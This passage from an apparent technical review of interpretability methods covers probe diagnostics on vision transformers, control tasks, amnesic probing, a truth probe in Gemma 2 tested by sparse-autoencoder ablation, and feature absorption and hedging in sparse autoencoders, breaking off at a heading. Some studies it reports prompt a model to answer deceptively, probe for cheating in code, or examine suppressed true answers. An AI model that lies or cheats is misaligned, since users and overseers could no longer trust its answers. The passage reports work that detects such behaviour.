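Kutluozen and colleagues first tried the diagnostics in a simulation where they knew the right answer. They drew random points from a square and used each point's two coordinates as the quantities. They passed the points through 256 fixed random cosines and then through a small ReLU network with layers of 4 to 1,024 neurons. They left some networks with their random weights and trained the others to output the coordinates through a linear readout.

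The forward R² of the random networks rose with width and was close to 1 by a width of about 100, but their reverse R² levelled off near 0.2. Among the trained networks with a width of 1,024, those trained with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, had a reverse R² of 0.99, and those trained without it had 0.78. Both groups had a forward R² of 1.000, so an ordinary probe could not have distinguished them.

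The researchers had expected weight decay to have this effect. A readout needs large weights to read a quantity from a direction along which the activation varies only slightly, so penalising large weights should push the quantity into directions with more variance. The result fits this explanation, but the penalty applied to every weight in the network, so the experiment doesn't isolate the role of the readout.

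The other two diagnostics were less decisive in wide networks. The random networks' spectral concentration rose from 0.16 at a width of 4 to 0.71 at a width of 1,024. When the researchers trained probes on points near the centre of the square and tested them further out, probes on wide random networks did almost as well as probes on trained ones.

The ceiling on reverse R² helps explain the random networks' low scores. In a random network of width 1,024, the top two principal components held only about 25 per cent of the variance, so a reverse R² of 0.2 was already about 80 per cent of the maximum. These networks scored poorly mainly because their variance was spread over hundreds of directions, although their leading directions were substantially related to the coordinates.

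### Six pretrained vision transformers

For the main experiment, Kutluozen and colleagues generated 10,000 cartoon scenes in each of two styles, underwater and Western. Each scene contains four people and two animals, and the quantities are their twelve position coordinates. They tested six pretrained vision transformers. DINOv2 and three sizes of DINOv3 learned from images without labels, DeiT learned to classify images, and CLIP learned to match images with text. For each, they also tested a network with the same architecture and random weights.

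In the table, the first number in each cell is for the pretrained network and the second for the random one. The transfer column gives the correlation between predicted and true positions when the probe was trained on the other style.

| Network | Forward R² | Reverse R² | Share of ceiling | Spectral concentration | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3, small | 0.86 / 0.45 | 0.257 / 0.023 | 0.38 / 0.04 | 0.27 / 0.03 | 0.47 / 0.09 |
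| DINOv3, base | 0.91 / 0.66 | 0.188 / 0.023 | 0.31 / 0.04 | 0.26 / 0.03 | 0.46 / 0.10 |
| DINOv3, large | 0.91 / 0.74 | 0.169 / 0.024 | 0.26 / 0.05 | 0.24 / 0.02 | 0.48 / 0.06 |
| DINOv2, base | 0.91 / 0.58 | 0.224 / 0.028 | 0.35 / 0.05 | 0.26 / 0.04 | 0.34 / 0.07 |
| DeiT, base | 0.89 / 0.55 | 0.186 / 0.020 | 0.27 / 0.04 | 0.23 / 0.02 | 0.26 / 0.02 |
| CLIP, base | 0.87 / 0.45 | 0.174 / 0.020 | 0.27 / 0.04 | 0.21 / 0.02 | 0.34 / 0.31 |

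The forward scores separate pretrained networks from random ones, but the reverse scores separate them much more clearly. For the base size of DINOv3, the forward score is about 1.4 times the random network's, and the reverse score is about eight times the random network's. Still, none of the six networks is close to a linear world model of the positions. In the DINOv3 family, the positions can be decoded better from larger networks but account for a smaller share of those networks' variance.

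The random networks' scores depend on how the researchers fit the probe. The random network at DINOv3's base size scored 0.66 when they tuned the probe's penalty on large weights by cross-validation, but only 0.33 when they used the same fixed penalty for every network. The activations of random networks had 14 to 29 times less variance than those of trained networks, so a probe on them needs larger weights, which a fixed penalty restricts. Without tuning the penalty, the researchers would have greatly overestimated what pretraining adds.

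ResNet-50, an older kind of vision network, did worse on the forward measure after pretraining (0.93) than before (0.95). Kutluozen and colleagues left it out of their counts because its normalisation layers make a fair random control hard to define.

Raw pixels are a still stronger baseline. When the researchers shrank the images to 32 by 32 pixels and trained a linear probe on the pixel values, its forward R² was 0.995, higher than for any of the networks. The pixels also reached 42 per cent of their reverse ceiling, more than any network in the table. Neither score alone can therefore show that a network has learned anything about position, because a network whose representation merely stays close to its input could score as well.

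Something like this seems to have happened on dSprites and 3D Shapes, two sets of simple synthetic images. The random version of DINOv3 had reverse scores of 0.61 and 0.67 on them, against 0.09 and 0.11 for the pretrained version. On a third set, the comparison depended on whether the researchers used the raw reverse score or the share of the ceiling. In two of the six pairs of network and dataset they tested across these sets, whether the random or pretrained version did better depended on how they coded the quantities as numbers. The results on 20,000 photographs of celebrities, which covered 40 attributes such as facial features, were closer to those of the main experiment. Pretrained networks reached 28 to 36 per cent of their ceiling, and random ones 7 to 11 per cent.

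### Quantities that do not dominate the variance

Most of these low scores are compatible with a representation-level claim, which doesn't require any particular share of the activation's variance to be related to q. A network that encodes positions perfectly will have a low reverse score for position if it also encodes colour, texture and many other things, as a general-purpose vision network should. Kutluozen and colleagues accept this. They don't expect pretrained networks to have linear world models, and they treat the definition as one end of a scale.

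Variance is also a poor guide to what a network uses. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained small networks to compute two features of a list of 32 binary inputs. The easy feature was the value of a single input, and the hard one was whether the number of ones among four other inputs was odd. The networks computed both perfectly on new lists.

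In *Representation biases*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) measured how strongly a network represented each fact by predicting the network's activations from that fact. For a single quantity, this amounts to the reverse R². The easy fact explained over 50 per cent of the variance in the last hidden layer's activations, while the hard one explained only around 5 per cent. Part of the reason is that networks learn easy things first. The gap narrowed when the researchers trained a network on the hard fact before the easy one.

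In one of these networks, they also moved the activations along the direction that separates odd from even. This flipped the network's answers about the hard fact but, unless the push was extremely large, did not change its answers about the easy one. The network was using this direction, even though a reverse score would make it look marginal. As with the truth probe discussed later, an intervention was needed to show this. The easy fact illustrates the opposite mistake, since a linear probe could decode it with at least 98 per cent accuracy from an untrained network.

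The diagnostics are linear, so they also give low scores to curved encodings. Suppose that a layer of two neurons holds h = (cos θ, sin θ), where the angle θ is uniformly distributed from −π to π. The angle determines the activation completely, but its reverse R² is only 3/π², or about 0.30, because a straight line fits a circle badly. If the researcher codes the angle as its sine and cosine instead, the score is 1. A low score is therefore evidence only that the quantities, as coded, don't linearly explain most of the layer's variance.

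### Control tasks and other baselines

A representation-level claim needs a suitable baseline, even if it doesn't need a linear world model. Before the work on random vision networks, researchers had mostly worried about the probe, since a flexible enough probe can learn a task from the labels while relying little on what the network encodes. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. They trained probes on ELMo, a language model built from recurrent networks, to label each word in a text with one of 45 parts of speech.

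For comparison, they made up a control task. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and kept it wherever the word occurred, so that "dog" might always count as an adverb. The network can't have learned these labels, so a probe can only do well by recognising each word and memorising its label. The gap between the two scores is the probe's selectivity:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

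A linear probe was right on 97.2 per cent of words in the real task and 71.2 per cent in the control task, so its selectivity was 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 neurons scored 97.3 and 92.8 per cent, a selectivity of 4.5. The second probe's accuracy on the real task is much weaker evidence about ELMo, because it could learn arbitrary labels almost as well. Shrinking its hidden layer to ten neurons raised selectivity to 16.6 and barely reduced accuracy on the real task. Dropout, then the most popular way to constrain such probes, did not reliably help.

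Selectivity can also differ between trained and random networks when probe accuracy is nearly the same. Linear probes for parts of speech were right 96.6 per cent of the time on ELMo's second layer and 96.3 per cent on an untrained version, but selectivity was 31.4 for the trained layer and 20.6 for the untrained one. Hewitt and Liang infer that the probes on the untrained network relied more on recognising individual words, which were harder to identify from the trained layer. If so, the similar accuracies don't show that the second layer learned almost nothing about parts of speech.

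*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks don't resemble real language, where "love" can be a noun or a verb. The best strategy for a control task is to memorise each word's label and guess the most common label for unfamiliar words. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that only the probe can be responsible for success on random labels. A network that represents the identity of each word makes the labels easier to memorise, whatever the probe. Judged by selectivity, the paper's prompt-based probe was the least trustworthy of those compared, although other tests had suggested the opposite. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes a different measure, the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the activations. This number rises with the probe's complexity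 as well as its mistakes.

A simpler check is to shuffle the labels across examples. *Knowing Before Answering* (2026) trained probes for a three-way distinction in language models, and they were right 69 to 91 per cent of the time with real labels and 33 per cent with shuffled ones. This is reassuring, but shuffling tests less than a control task does, because it leaves nothing to connect the labels of new examples to those in the training set. Even a probe that could memorise without limit should therefore fall to chance. In Hewitt and Liang's control task, a word keeps its random label in new sentences, so memorising the labels improves a probe's accuracy.

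A control is most useful when it reproduces the shortcut a probe is likely to use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict whether patching in a hidden state from a model's chain of reasoning would succeed. States from early in the chain succeeded more often, so a probe could do well using only a state's position. The researchers therefore trained control probes on real labels shuffled among states from the same position. The real probes did better than the control probes in all 50 cases.

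A probe may also exploit a shortcut in the input. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) counts a probe as evidence of information inside the model only if it beats both always guessing the most common answer and a classifier that sees only the question text. *Excess Separability* (2026), on detecting whether a model saw a benchmark during training, similarly calls for a control with random labels and a comparison with the best classifier based on surface differences between the texts.

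None of the six vision transformers meets that standard for position, since a linear probe on raw pixels beats them all. Position is still plainly decodable from DINOv3's activations, so the pixel result doesn't show that DINOv3 fails to encode it. The result undermines the claim that the network makes position easier to read than it already was in these images. Testing whether pretraining made position more decodable than the architecture alone would requires a comparison with the network with random weights, and all six transformers beat it.

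## A truth probe in Gemma 2

A network doesn't necessarily use every quantity that a probe can decode from its activations. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied this in the language model Gemma 2 as it judged whether factual statements were true. They split a truth probe into the latents of a sparse autoencoder, removed some of those latents while the model was running, and counted how many of its answers changed. Earlier studies also tested probes by removing what the probes found, and their results were hard to interpret too.

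### Amnesic probing

In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues reasoned that if a model uses a property for a task, removing that property from its activations should make the model worse at the task. They tested this on BERT, a language model trained to fill in missing words.

To remove a property, they trained a linear probe for it and then deleted the direction the probe relied on. For a binary property and a probe with weight vector w of length 1, this means replacing h with

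h − (w·h)w

They trained a new probe on what remained, deleted its direction too, and continued until no linear probe could beat always guessing the most common label by more than one percentage point. This procedure is called iterative nullspace projection (INLP). Since any deletion may harm a model, they also deleted an equal number of random directions for comparison.

The table shows their results for BERT's final layer. All figures are percentages except the number of directions. BERT's input included the word it had to predict, so its accuracy started at about 94 per cent.

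| Property | Probe accuracy | Most common label | Directions removed | Word prediction after removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (coarse) | 92.3 | 31.8 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of named entity | 93.5 | 86.1 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 59.3 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| Grammatical dependency | 76.0 | 11.4 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |

The start of a phrase is easy to decode, but removing this information from BERT's final layer did not harm word prediction. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use it earlier. When they hid the target word and removed the information from one layer at a time, removing it from layers 5 and 7 had the largest effect, though even that was small. The final-layer result therefore shows only that the last step of word prediction doesn't need this information.

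### Damage and incomplete removal

The result for grammatical dependency is harder to interpret because the procedure removed 738 directions from BERT's 768-dimensional activations, leaving only 30 dimensions. Elazar and colleagues checked whether this had removed other useful information by giving the model the correct labels back and retraining its output step. Accuracy recovered fully for part of speech but only to 73.8 per cent for dependency, so removing the dependency directions had also removed other useful information.

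Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the experiment and found that random removal did more damage than INLP for two of three properties. They also tried mean projection and LEACE, which are more precise and removed only 41 directions for dependency. Word prediction fell by 85 points with INLP, 15 with mean projection and 7 with LEACE, while removing 41 random directions lowered it by less than half a point. BERT seems to use this information, but the size of the effect depends heavily on the removal method.

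Removal can also be incomplete, because INLP deletes only what a linear probe can find, and later layers may rebuild the property from what is left. When Elazar and colleagues removed part of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers, probes on later layers lost only 6 to 13 points of accuracy.

Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, measured completeness with separate probes, on a scale from 0 to 1. They changed how BERT represented the number (singular or plural) of a sentence's subject. INLP scored 0.33. AlterRep, which uses the same kind of classifiers but switches singular to plural instead of deleting the distinction, scored 1.00. Both methods disturbed BERT's representation of a nearby noun's number to a similar degree. Canby and colleagues point out that no English sentence has a subject without a number, so the probes' training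 data contained no activations like those INLP produced. This may partly explain INLP's low score.

### Two rankings of the same latents

Tiwari and colleagues took their probe from *Truth is Universal* (2024). Its main component is a truth direction, which they found by regressing activations on two labels, whether the statement is true and whether it is negated. The second label keeps the probe from confusing falsehood with the word "not". The statements were about cities, inventors, animals, chemical elements and similar subjects, and the prompt told Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to answer deceptively with "True" or "False". The probe separated true statements from false ones with an AUC of 0.98 at the last token of the prompt in layer 20.

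They then used an existing sparse autoencoder with 16,384 latents for the same layer. If fᵢ is the activity of latent i and dᵢ is its direction, the probe's reading is roughly

w·h ≈ Σ fᵢ (w·dᵢ)

The first ranking orders latents by their alignment with the probe,

|cᵢ| = |w·dᵢ|

which is how much the probe's reading would change if latent i became one unit more active. It takes no account of how often or how strongly the latent is active in practice.

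The second ranking uses the model's answer. A model gives each possible next token a score, called a logit, and the difference

M(x) = logit(True) − logit(False)

is positive when the model prefers "True". The sensitivity of the answer to latent i is

Aᵢ = E |∂M(x)/∂fᵢ|

In words, this is the average size of the change in M per unit of activity, for a very small change in the latent.

The rankings had little in common. They shared 2 of their top 16 latents, 12 of their top 100 and 22 of their top 200, or about 12 per cent in each case. The rank correlation was 0.10, where 1 would mean the same order. The overlap was still far above chance, since random rankings would share an average of 0.6 latents in their top 100.

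### What ablation changed

Tiwari and colleagues compared three groups of equal size. The shared latents ranked near the top of both lists, the probe-only latents ranked high for alignment but not for sensitivity, and the random latents came from the rest of the dictionary. They ablated a group S by subtracting its contribution,

h̃ = h − Σ fᵢdᵢ, summed over the latents in S

and then let the model finish its computation. Donnelly and Roegiest's test on the sentiment neuron lacked this last step.

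In the main comparison, ablating 16 shared latents flipped 13 per cent of the model's answers, and ablating 54 flipped 27 per cent. Ablating probe-only latents flipped 6 per cent, and ablating random latents flipped 1 per cent. The model still answered "True" or "False" every time, so the flips were not a sign that it had stopped working.

The effect was smaller in the robustness checks. Over five random seeds, with 23 latents per group, the averages were 10.5 per cent for shared latents, 5.9 for probe-only and 1.0 for random. When the researchers chose the latents on half of the 1,600 statements and tested them on the other half, the figures were 12.2, 8.5 and 1.0 per cent. This held-out test matters most, because the sensitivity ranking uses the same margin M that determines whether an answer flips. In it, the effect of shared latents was about 1.4 times that of probe-only ones, compared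 with more than four times in the most favourable comparison.

Another of their experiments shows that it is too strong to conclude that the probe mostly reads latents the model ignores. They trained a mask to find the latents that contribute most to the probe's reading on these statements, taking into account both alignment and activity. The table compares sets of 16 latents, with results averaged over five seeds.

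| Latents ablated | Answers flipped (%) | Change in the probe's reading (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen by the mask | 17.6 | 39.9 |
| Shared | 12.1 | 4.9 |
| Most aligned with the probe | 6.1 | 16.4 |
| Highest sensitivity | 5.4 | 5.5 |
| Random | 0.8 | 0.2 |

The mask's latents changed both the probe's reading and the model's answers the most, although only three of them were among the 16 most aligned with the probe. The probe therefore depends on latents that affect the answer, but trying to find them from its weights alone fails, because a latent can be closely aligned with the probe and hardly ever active. Tiwari and colleagues accept that the failure is specific to alignment without activity, which is a narrower conclusion than their title suggests.

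They also removed the whole truth direction from layer 20, which flipped 18.1 per cent of answers. The model was thus using something along this direction, but most of its answers stayed the same.

### Flips towards "False"

Ablating the shared latents did not make the model more honest. In a test on 800 statements, 86 answers changed from "True" to "False" and only 4 changed the other way. Accuracy fell from 40.3 to 33.0 per cent. The imbalance arose partly because the model had answered "True" to 710 of the 800 statements, so there were few "False" answers to flip.

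The latents might carry information about whether a statement is true, or they might just push the model towards the word "True" whatever the statement says. The published counts give some evidence about which. Accuracy fell by 58 statements, so at least 70 of the 86 answers that ablation changed to "False" must have been correct before. Ablation therefore flipped more than a fifth of the model's correct "True" answers, of which there were at most 322, but at most about 4 per cent of its incorrect ones.

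This could be because the latents were more active on true statements. But the model had been told to lie, so it may also have been less sure of "True" when the statement was true. A general push towards "False" would then flip more of those answers. Comparing the average change in M on true and false statements would help separate the two explanations.

The results come from one model, one layer, one sparse autoencoder and one task. The effect also varied by topic, from 24 per cent of answers about Spanish-English translation to none of those about animal classes.

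The autoencoder is a further source of error. Its reconstructions had an average cosine similarity of 0.89 with the real activations, but this doesn't measure how much of a particular probe's signal they preserve. When Tiwari and colleagues tried to extend their method to a Qwen3-8B probe for cheating in code, only 26 per cent of the probe's margin survived reconstruction. Ablating 50 latents flipped 32.7 per cent of the probe's classifications on reconstructed activations but only 2.1 per cent on the real ones. For the Gemma probe, ablating 16 latents changed the reading on real activations by 40 per cent, so the autoencoder must capture a good part of that probe's signal.

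### Redundancy and steering

A model can use a quantity and still give the same answers after someone removes it from one place. Suppose that two neurons each hold q, which is either +1 or −1, and that the model answers "True" when their sum is positive. Setting one neuron to zero halves the sum but never changes its sign, so the flip rate is zero even though the model uses both neurons. Measuring the change in M would reveal the effect here, but not in a model that uses a backup copy of q only when the main one is missing.

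At least one large model appears to encode truth redundantly. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) used INLP to extract truth directions from Llama-3.3-70B, training on several kinds of truth and lying together. The first five directions were at right angles to one another, and each was accurate across all the kinds, so removing any one would leave truth easy to decode from the others.

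Instead of removing information from an activation, a researcher can add it, either by pushing the activation along a direction or by patching, which copies the component that a probe has identified from one input's activation into another's. Barez and colleagues note that patching tests whether the information is sufficient to produce a behaviour, whereas amnesic probing tests what happens without it. Success shows that the model responds to the change, but a strong push may produce activations that no ordinary input would, and the response is then weak evidence about what the model normally does.

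Good probe directions are often poor for steering. Ying and colleagues used theirs to steer a smaller Llama model on factual questions, and measured the difference in log probability between the correct answer and a wrong one. Directions for particular kinds of truth increased this difference by 0.05 on average, while a general truth direction reduced it by 0.07. Both effects are small, and the general direction also reflected how the model flatters users, which has little to do with trivia.

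In *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), a probe classified statements as true or false without error, but steering along its direction did not change the model's answers in an orderly way as the steering strength increased. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) compares two ablations on 25 prompts for which the model Minerva-7B had suppressed the true answer. Removing the direction that a linear probe used to detect falsehood never restored the true answer, while removing a direction tied to the false word restored it 11 times. Removing the probe's direction changed the output in only three cases, no more than a control ablation with an unrelated word. The sample is small, but the difference between 11 and 0 is clear.

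### Effects that change with the context

So far, the argument has treated the effect of a latent as fixed. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, tested this in Gemma-2-2B with three sparse autoencoders. For each latent i they selected, they took up to 64 contexts c in which it was active and computed

Δᵢ(c) = logits without latent i − logits with latent i

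for every possible next token. They used the autoencoder's reconstruction in both cases, so that reconstruction error would not affect the difference. If a latent always did the same thing, its Δᵢ(c) would point in the same direction in every context.

Some of the latents were active in at least 90 per cent of examples of a task such as copying a word from earlier in the prompt. They mattered to these tasks. In one dictionary, ablating nine of them reduced accuracy on a labelling task from 100 to 18.4 per cent, while ablating nine other latents that were similarly active left it at 93.6 per cent on average. Yet of 239 selections across four tasks and the three dictionaries, only three had a consistent direction. For 74, the effects were spread over many directions, and for 159 they fitted none of the patterns the researchers tested for. The lack of a consistent direction makes sense for copying,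 because a latent that helps to copy "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another has to raise a different logit each time.

Latents selected for linking cities to their countries were somewhat more regular. About a fifth of those with enough data had effects with some low-dimensional structure, but only 25 of 10,632 had effects with a single consistent direction. These counts depend on the researchers' thresholds and choice of latents, so they don't describe the dictionaries as a whole.

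The sensitivity score Aᵢ does not show this kind of variation because it averages absolute values. A latent that pushes towards "True" in half of the contexts and towards "False" in the other half scores as high as one that always pushes towards "True". Effects can also cancel within a group: when Tiwari and colleagues ablated their shared latents, the share of flipped answers rose to 31 per cent at 96 latents, then fell to 10 per cent at 126, because the last ones pushed the other way. However, Hoang and colleagues looked at the whole vocabulary, and a latent with scattered effects overall could still have a steady effect on the choice between two words.

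### Encoded, read by the probe, used by the model

The claim that Gemma 2 encodes truth at layer 20 requires a decoder that beats a suitable baseline on new statements. If the probe might have memorised its labels, checks such as control tasks are also needed. The claim doesn't require an intervention, and a failed intervention would not refute it. Tiwari and colleagues ablated latents in groups, so their results don't support a feature-level claim about any single latent.

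The claim that the probe reads a particular latent requires evidence of the latent's contribution, fᵢ(w·dᵢ), on real inputs, not just alignment. The dictionary must also preserve the probe's signal, and the probe must be stable. Tiwari and colleagues rejected a logistic regression probe as unstable, even though it was at least 98 per cent accurate on its training data. Changing the strength of its penalty on large weights could replace most of its top 30 latents, so there was no definite set of latents that it read.

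Showing that a model uses a set of latents requires intervening on them while the model is running and finding a larger effect on a named behaviour than a matched control produces. The held-out test in Gemma 2 meets this standard for the shared latents. An intervention that has no effect is evidence against use only to the extent that the removal was complete and there was no other copy of the information that the model could use instead.

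Claiming that the model uses truth requires more evidence than claiming that it uses certain latents. The evidence must show that the effect depends on whether the statement is true, and that neither the model's confidence nor a general preference for one answer explains this dependence. The flips in Gemma 2 suggest this but don't yet establish it.

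## First-letter spelling in sparse autoencoders

Every word has a known first letter, so researchers can test whether a latent that seems to mean "starts with S" is active on every word that starts with S. It is harder to check whether a dictionary has the latents it should for something like truth, because nobody knows in advance what those latents are.

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, ran this test on hundreds of sparse autoencoders. They gave Gemma-2-2B a few worked examples, such as "tartan has the first letter: T", then a new word to complete, and recorded the activation at the new word. The model is good at this task, so it must encode the answer. The researchers trained a linear probe on the activations for each of the 26 letters, then found the latent in each autoencoder whose encoder weights had the highest cosine similarity with the probe. Choosing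 the latent with a top-1 probe instead gave almost the same results.

Most of the dictionaries came from Gemma Scope, a collection released by Google DeepMind, and had about 16,000 or 65,000 latents. For most letters, one or two latents clearly stood out, but no dictionary's best latents matched the F1 scores of the linear probes.

### The word "short"

In one dictionary for layer 3, latent 6510 looks like a detector for words starting with S, with an F1 score of 0.81. If its precision were perfect, that score would mean it misses about 32 per cent of S words. It misses "short", for example, although the probe classifies the word correctly and the model can spell it. Latent 1085, which responds to "short", "SHORT" and other variants of the word, is active instead.

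Latent 1085's direction has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the S probe, about a fifth of latent 6510's. But on the word "short", latent 1085 is about five times as active as latent 6510 normally is on S words, so it contributes about as much of the S direction as latent 6510 normally does.

To test whether the model uses this contribution, Chanin and colleagues ablated latents one at a time and measured the change in the correct letter's logit relative to the average of the other 25. Ablating latent 1085 had by far the largest effect. When they first removed the probe's direction from latent 1085, ablating the remainder had no significant effect. The model was therefore using the small S component of a latent that most people would label "short". The researchers use the term absorption for cases where a specific latent takes over part of a general latent's function and the general latent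 does not activate on those inputs.

### The sparsity penalty for one word

Absorption lowers the loss that sparse autoencoders minimise. Let s and t be perpendicular directions of length 1, one for "starts with S" and the other for the word "short" itself, and suppose that the activation on "short" is

h = s + t

The natural dictionary has s and t as columns. On "short", both latents have activity 1, the reconstruction is exact, and the penalty is λ(1 + 1) = 2λ.

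Now replace the column t with (s + t)/√2, which also has length 1. A single latent can rebuild the activation, because

√2 × (s + t)/√2 = s + t

The penalty is now √2λ, or about 1.41λ, which is 29 per cent less than before, and the reconstruction is still exact. The S latent must be inactive on "short", since otherwise the reconstruction would contain too much of s. Giving the S latent the encoder weights s − t can achieve this. Its input on "short" is then (s − t)·(s + t) = 1 − 1 = 0. On another S word, say h = s + u with u perpendicular to both s and t, its input is 1 as before.

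Training can also get there gradually. If the "short" latent takes over a share δ of the S direction, the penalty is

λ(1 − δ + √(1 + δ²))

which falls steadily as δ goes from 0 to 1. The proof in *A is for Absorption* lets the absorbing column grow longer than 1, so its saving is larger, but the conclusion is the same when the columns have a fixed length.

Absorption reduces the sparsity penalty only when the quantities form a hierarchy, in which the specific one never occurs without the general one. Chanin and colleagues confirmed this in a simulation with four known directions. When the four were active independently, the autoencoder recovered each exactly. When one was active only if another was, the latent for the first absorbed the second. Absorption also occurred in a similar simulation with a top-k autoencoder, which has no sparsity penalty but limits how many latents can be active.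 In that case, absorption improves the reconstruction by freeing a place for another latent.

When the strength of the general direction varied, absorption was only partial. In one example, the general latent's activity fell from 1.00 to 0.22 when the specific quantity was also present. A researcher who counts any activity as a detection wouldn't notice this drop.

### Dictionary size and sparsity

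The performance of the best latents depends on how many latents are active at once. In Gemma Scope dictionaries, first-letter latents tended to have high precision and low recall when few latents were active, and the reverse when many were. Average F1 was highest with about 25 to 50 active latents in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second half, but no setting was best for every letter. Latents for rare letters such as Z did best in the sparsest dictionaries.

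A word counted as absorbed if the linear probe classified it correctly, none of the main latents for its first letter activated, and one other latent was at least slightly aligned with the probe and had a clearly larger ablation effect than any other. The absorption rate is the number of absorbed words divided by the number of words starting with the letter that the probe classified correctly. It was higher in larger dictionaries and in sparser ones. The effect of size is consistent with how absorption works, since a dictionary needs a latent for "short" before that latent can absorb anything, and larger dictionaries have more latents for individual words.

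The researchers found absorption in every sparse autoencoder they tested, including those they trained themselves on Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2 0.5B. Their measure probably understates it, because it doesn't count partial absorption or cases where several latents absorb the feature together. The measure also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, because by then the model has copied the letter to the end of the prompt and ablating latents at the word itself has little effect.

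Absorption also interferes with steering. The researchers tried to make the model name the wrong letter by switching off the latent for the true letter and switching on the latent for another. Even in the layers where this worked best, it changed the answer completely for some words and had no effect on others.

### Splitting

Bricken and colleagues had already found that a general latent in a small dictionary can become several specific ones in a larger dictionary, which is called splitting. For example, one latent for base64, a way of writing data as text, became separate latents for letters, digits and encoded ASCII. Splitting is easier to deal with than absorption because the parts are recognisable.

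A layer 0 dictionary has one latent for tokens starting with a lowercase "l" and another for tokens starting with a capital "L". Chanin and colleagues detected this split with top-k probes, counting a split whenever an additional latent raised F1 by more than 0.03. For L, adding a second latent raised F1 by about 0.08, and each further latent added less than 0.01. For N, no additional latent added as much as 0.01. They found more splits in sparser dictionaries.

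A top-2 probe can therefore recover a split quantity. Absorption is harder to undo this way because each absorbing latent may account for only one word, so a probe could need a great many latents to recover all the words.

### Hedging in narrow dictionaries

A smaller dictionary has less absorption, but it has the opposite problem, which *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) calls hedging. When a dictionary has too few latents to represent two correlated quantities separately, it mixes some of one quantity into the other's latent.

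The simplest simulation has a single latent and two perpendicular directions, s and t. The direction s is active on 25 per cent of inputs, and t is active on a fifth of those inputs and no others. Ideally the latent would learn only s, but it learned a mixture in which the t component was about a quarter as large as the s component.

Without the offsets and the sparsity penalty, the best mixture can be calculated exactly. A latent that points along s makes no error when s is active alone and a squared error of 1 when both are active, so its average error is 0.05. The direction with the lowest error has a t component 0.24 times its s component, and its average error is 0.038. It makes a small error on the common inputs, where s is active alone, but a much smaller error than the first latent on the rare inputs, where both are active. Minimizing squared error alone therefore produces the mixture.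 Chanin and colleagues found that adding the penalty did not move the minimum in this case.

Hedging can also occur without a hierarchy. When the two quantities were positively correlated, the latent still mixed them unless the penalty was strong enough. When they were negatively correlated, the latent subtracted some of the other quantity.

To look for hedging in language models, the researchers trained dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B, added 64 latents to each, and continued training both the enlarged dictionary and the original. If the old latents contained traces of quantities that had no latent, giving those quantities their own latents should remove the traces. The old latents' directions shifted more along the new latents' directions than along random ones. The effect was much stronger in dictionaries with 4,096 latents or fewer, but it was still present at 65,536, the largest size they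 tried.

Changing the size of a dictionary therefore trades one problem for the other. Matryoshka autoencoders have a similar trade-off. They reduce absorption by making the first few latents reconstruct the activation on their own, then the first few hundred, and so on. But the smallest groups act like very narrow dictionaries, so they hedge more.

### Adding latents from a larger dictionary

A dictionary of the right size might still provide canonical units. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) uses this term for a set of units that is unique, complete and impossible to break down further. The paper tests completeness by stitching, which means moving latents from a larger dictionary into a smaller one.

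The researchers used eight dictionaries for GPT-2 small, with between 768 and 98,304 latents, and two for Gemma 2 2B. Adding a latent from the 1,536-latent dictionary to the 768-latent one usually made the reconstruction worse if the smaller dictionary already had a direction whose cosine similarity to it was above 0.7, because the reconstruction then included the same information twice. Otherwise, adding the latent usually improved the reconstruction.

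By that standard, 657 of the 1,536 latents were new. One of them activated on the phrase "make sure", and the nearest directions in the smaller dictionary had a similarity of only about 0.3. The smaller dictionary's squared error was 3.29 on inputs where this latent was active and 2.70 elsewhere, a gap twice as large as the larger dictionary's. A search of the smaller dictionary for this phrase would probably find nothing, even though both dictionaries used activations from the same layer of the same model.

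### Breaking latents into parts

Larger dictionaries are more complete, but their latents are often combinations of simpler ones. Leask and colleagues, like Olah, illustrate this with coloured shapes. A small dictionary can represent a blue square with two active latents, one for the colour and one for the shape. A larger one can have a latent for each combination, so only one is active at a time. The sparsity penalty favours the larger dictionary because fewer latents are active, which is also why it favours absorption, even though the larger dictionary has no latent for blue.

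To see whether this happens in practice, the researchers trained a second sparse autoencoder on the 49,152 latent directions of a GPT-2 dictionary. This meta-SAE had 2,304 latents and used about four of them to rebuild each direction. It broke down a latent for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E. Here, too, a specific latent includes information about the first letter.

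Given descriptions of a latent's parts, the language model GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent from five options 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent by guessing. The parts also resembled the latents of a dictionary of about the same size trained directly on GPT-2's activations. But the meta-SAE explained only 55 per cent of the variance in the latents' directions, so this is good evidence that many latents have recognisable parts, but not that the parts account for all of them.

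### Different random seeds

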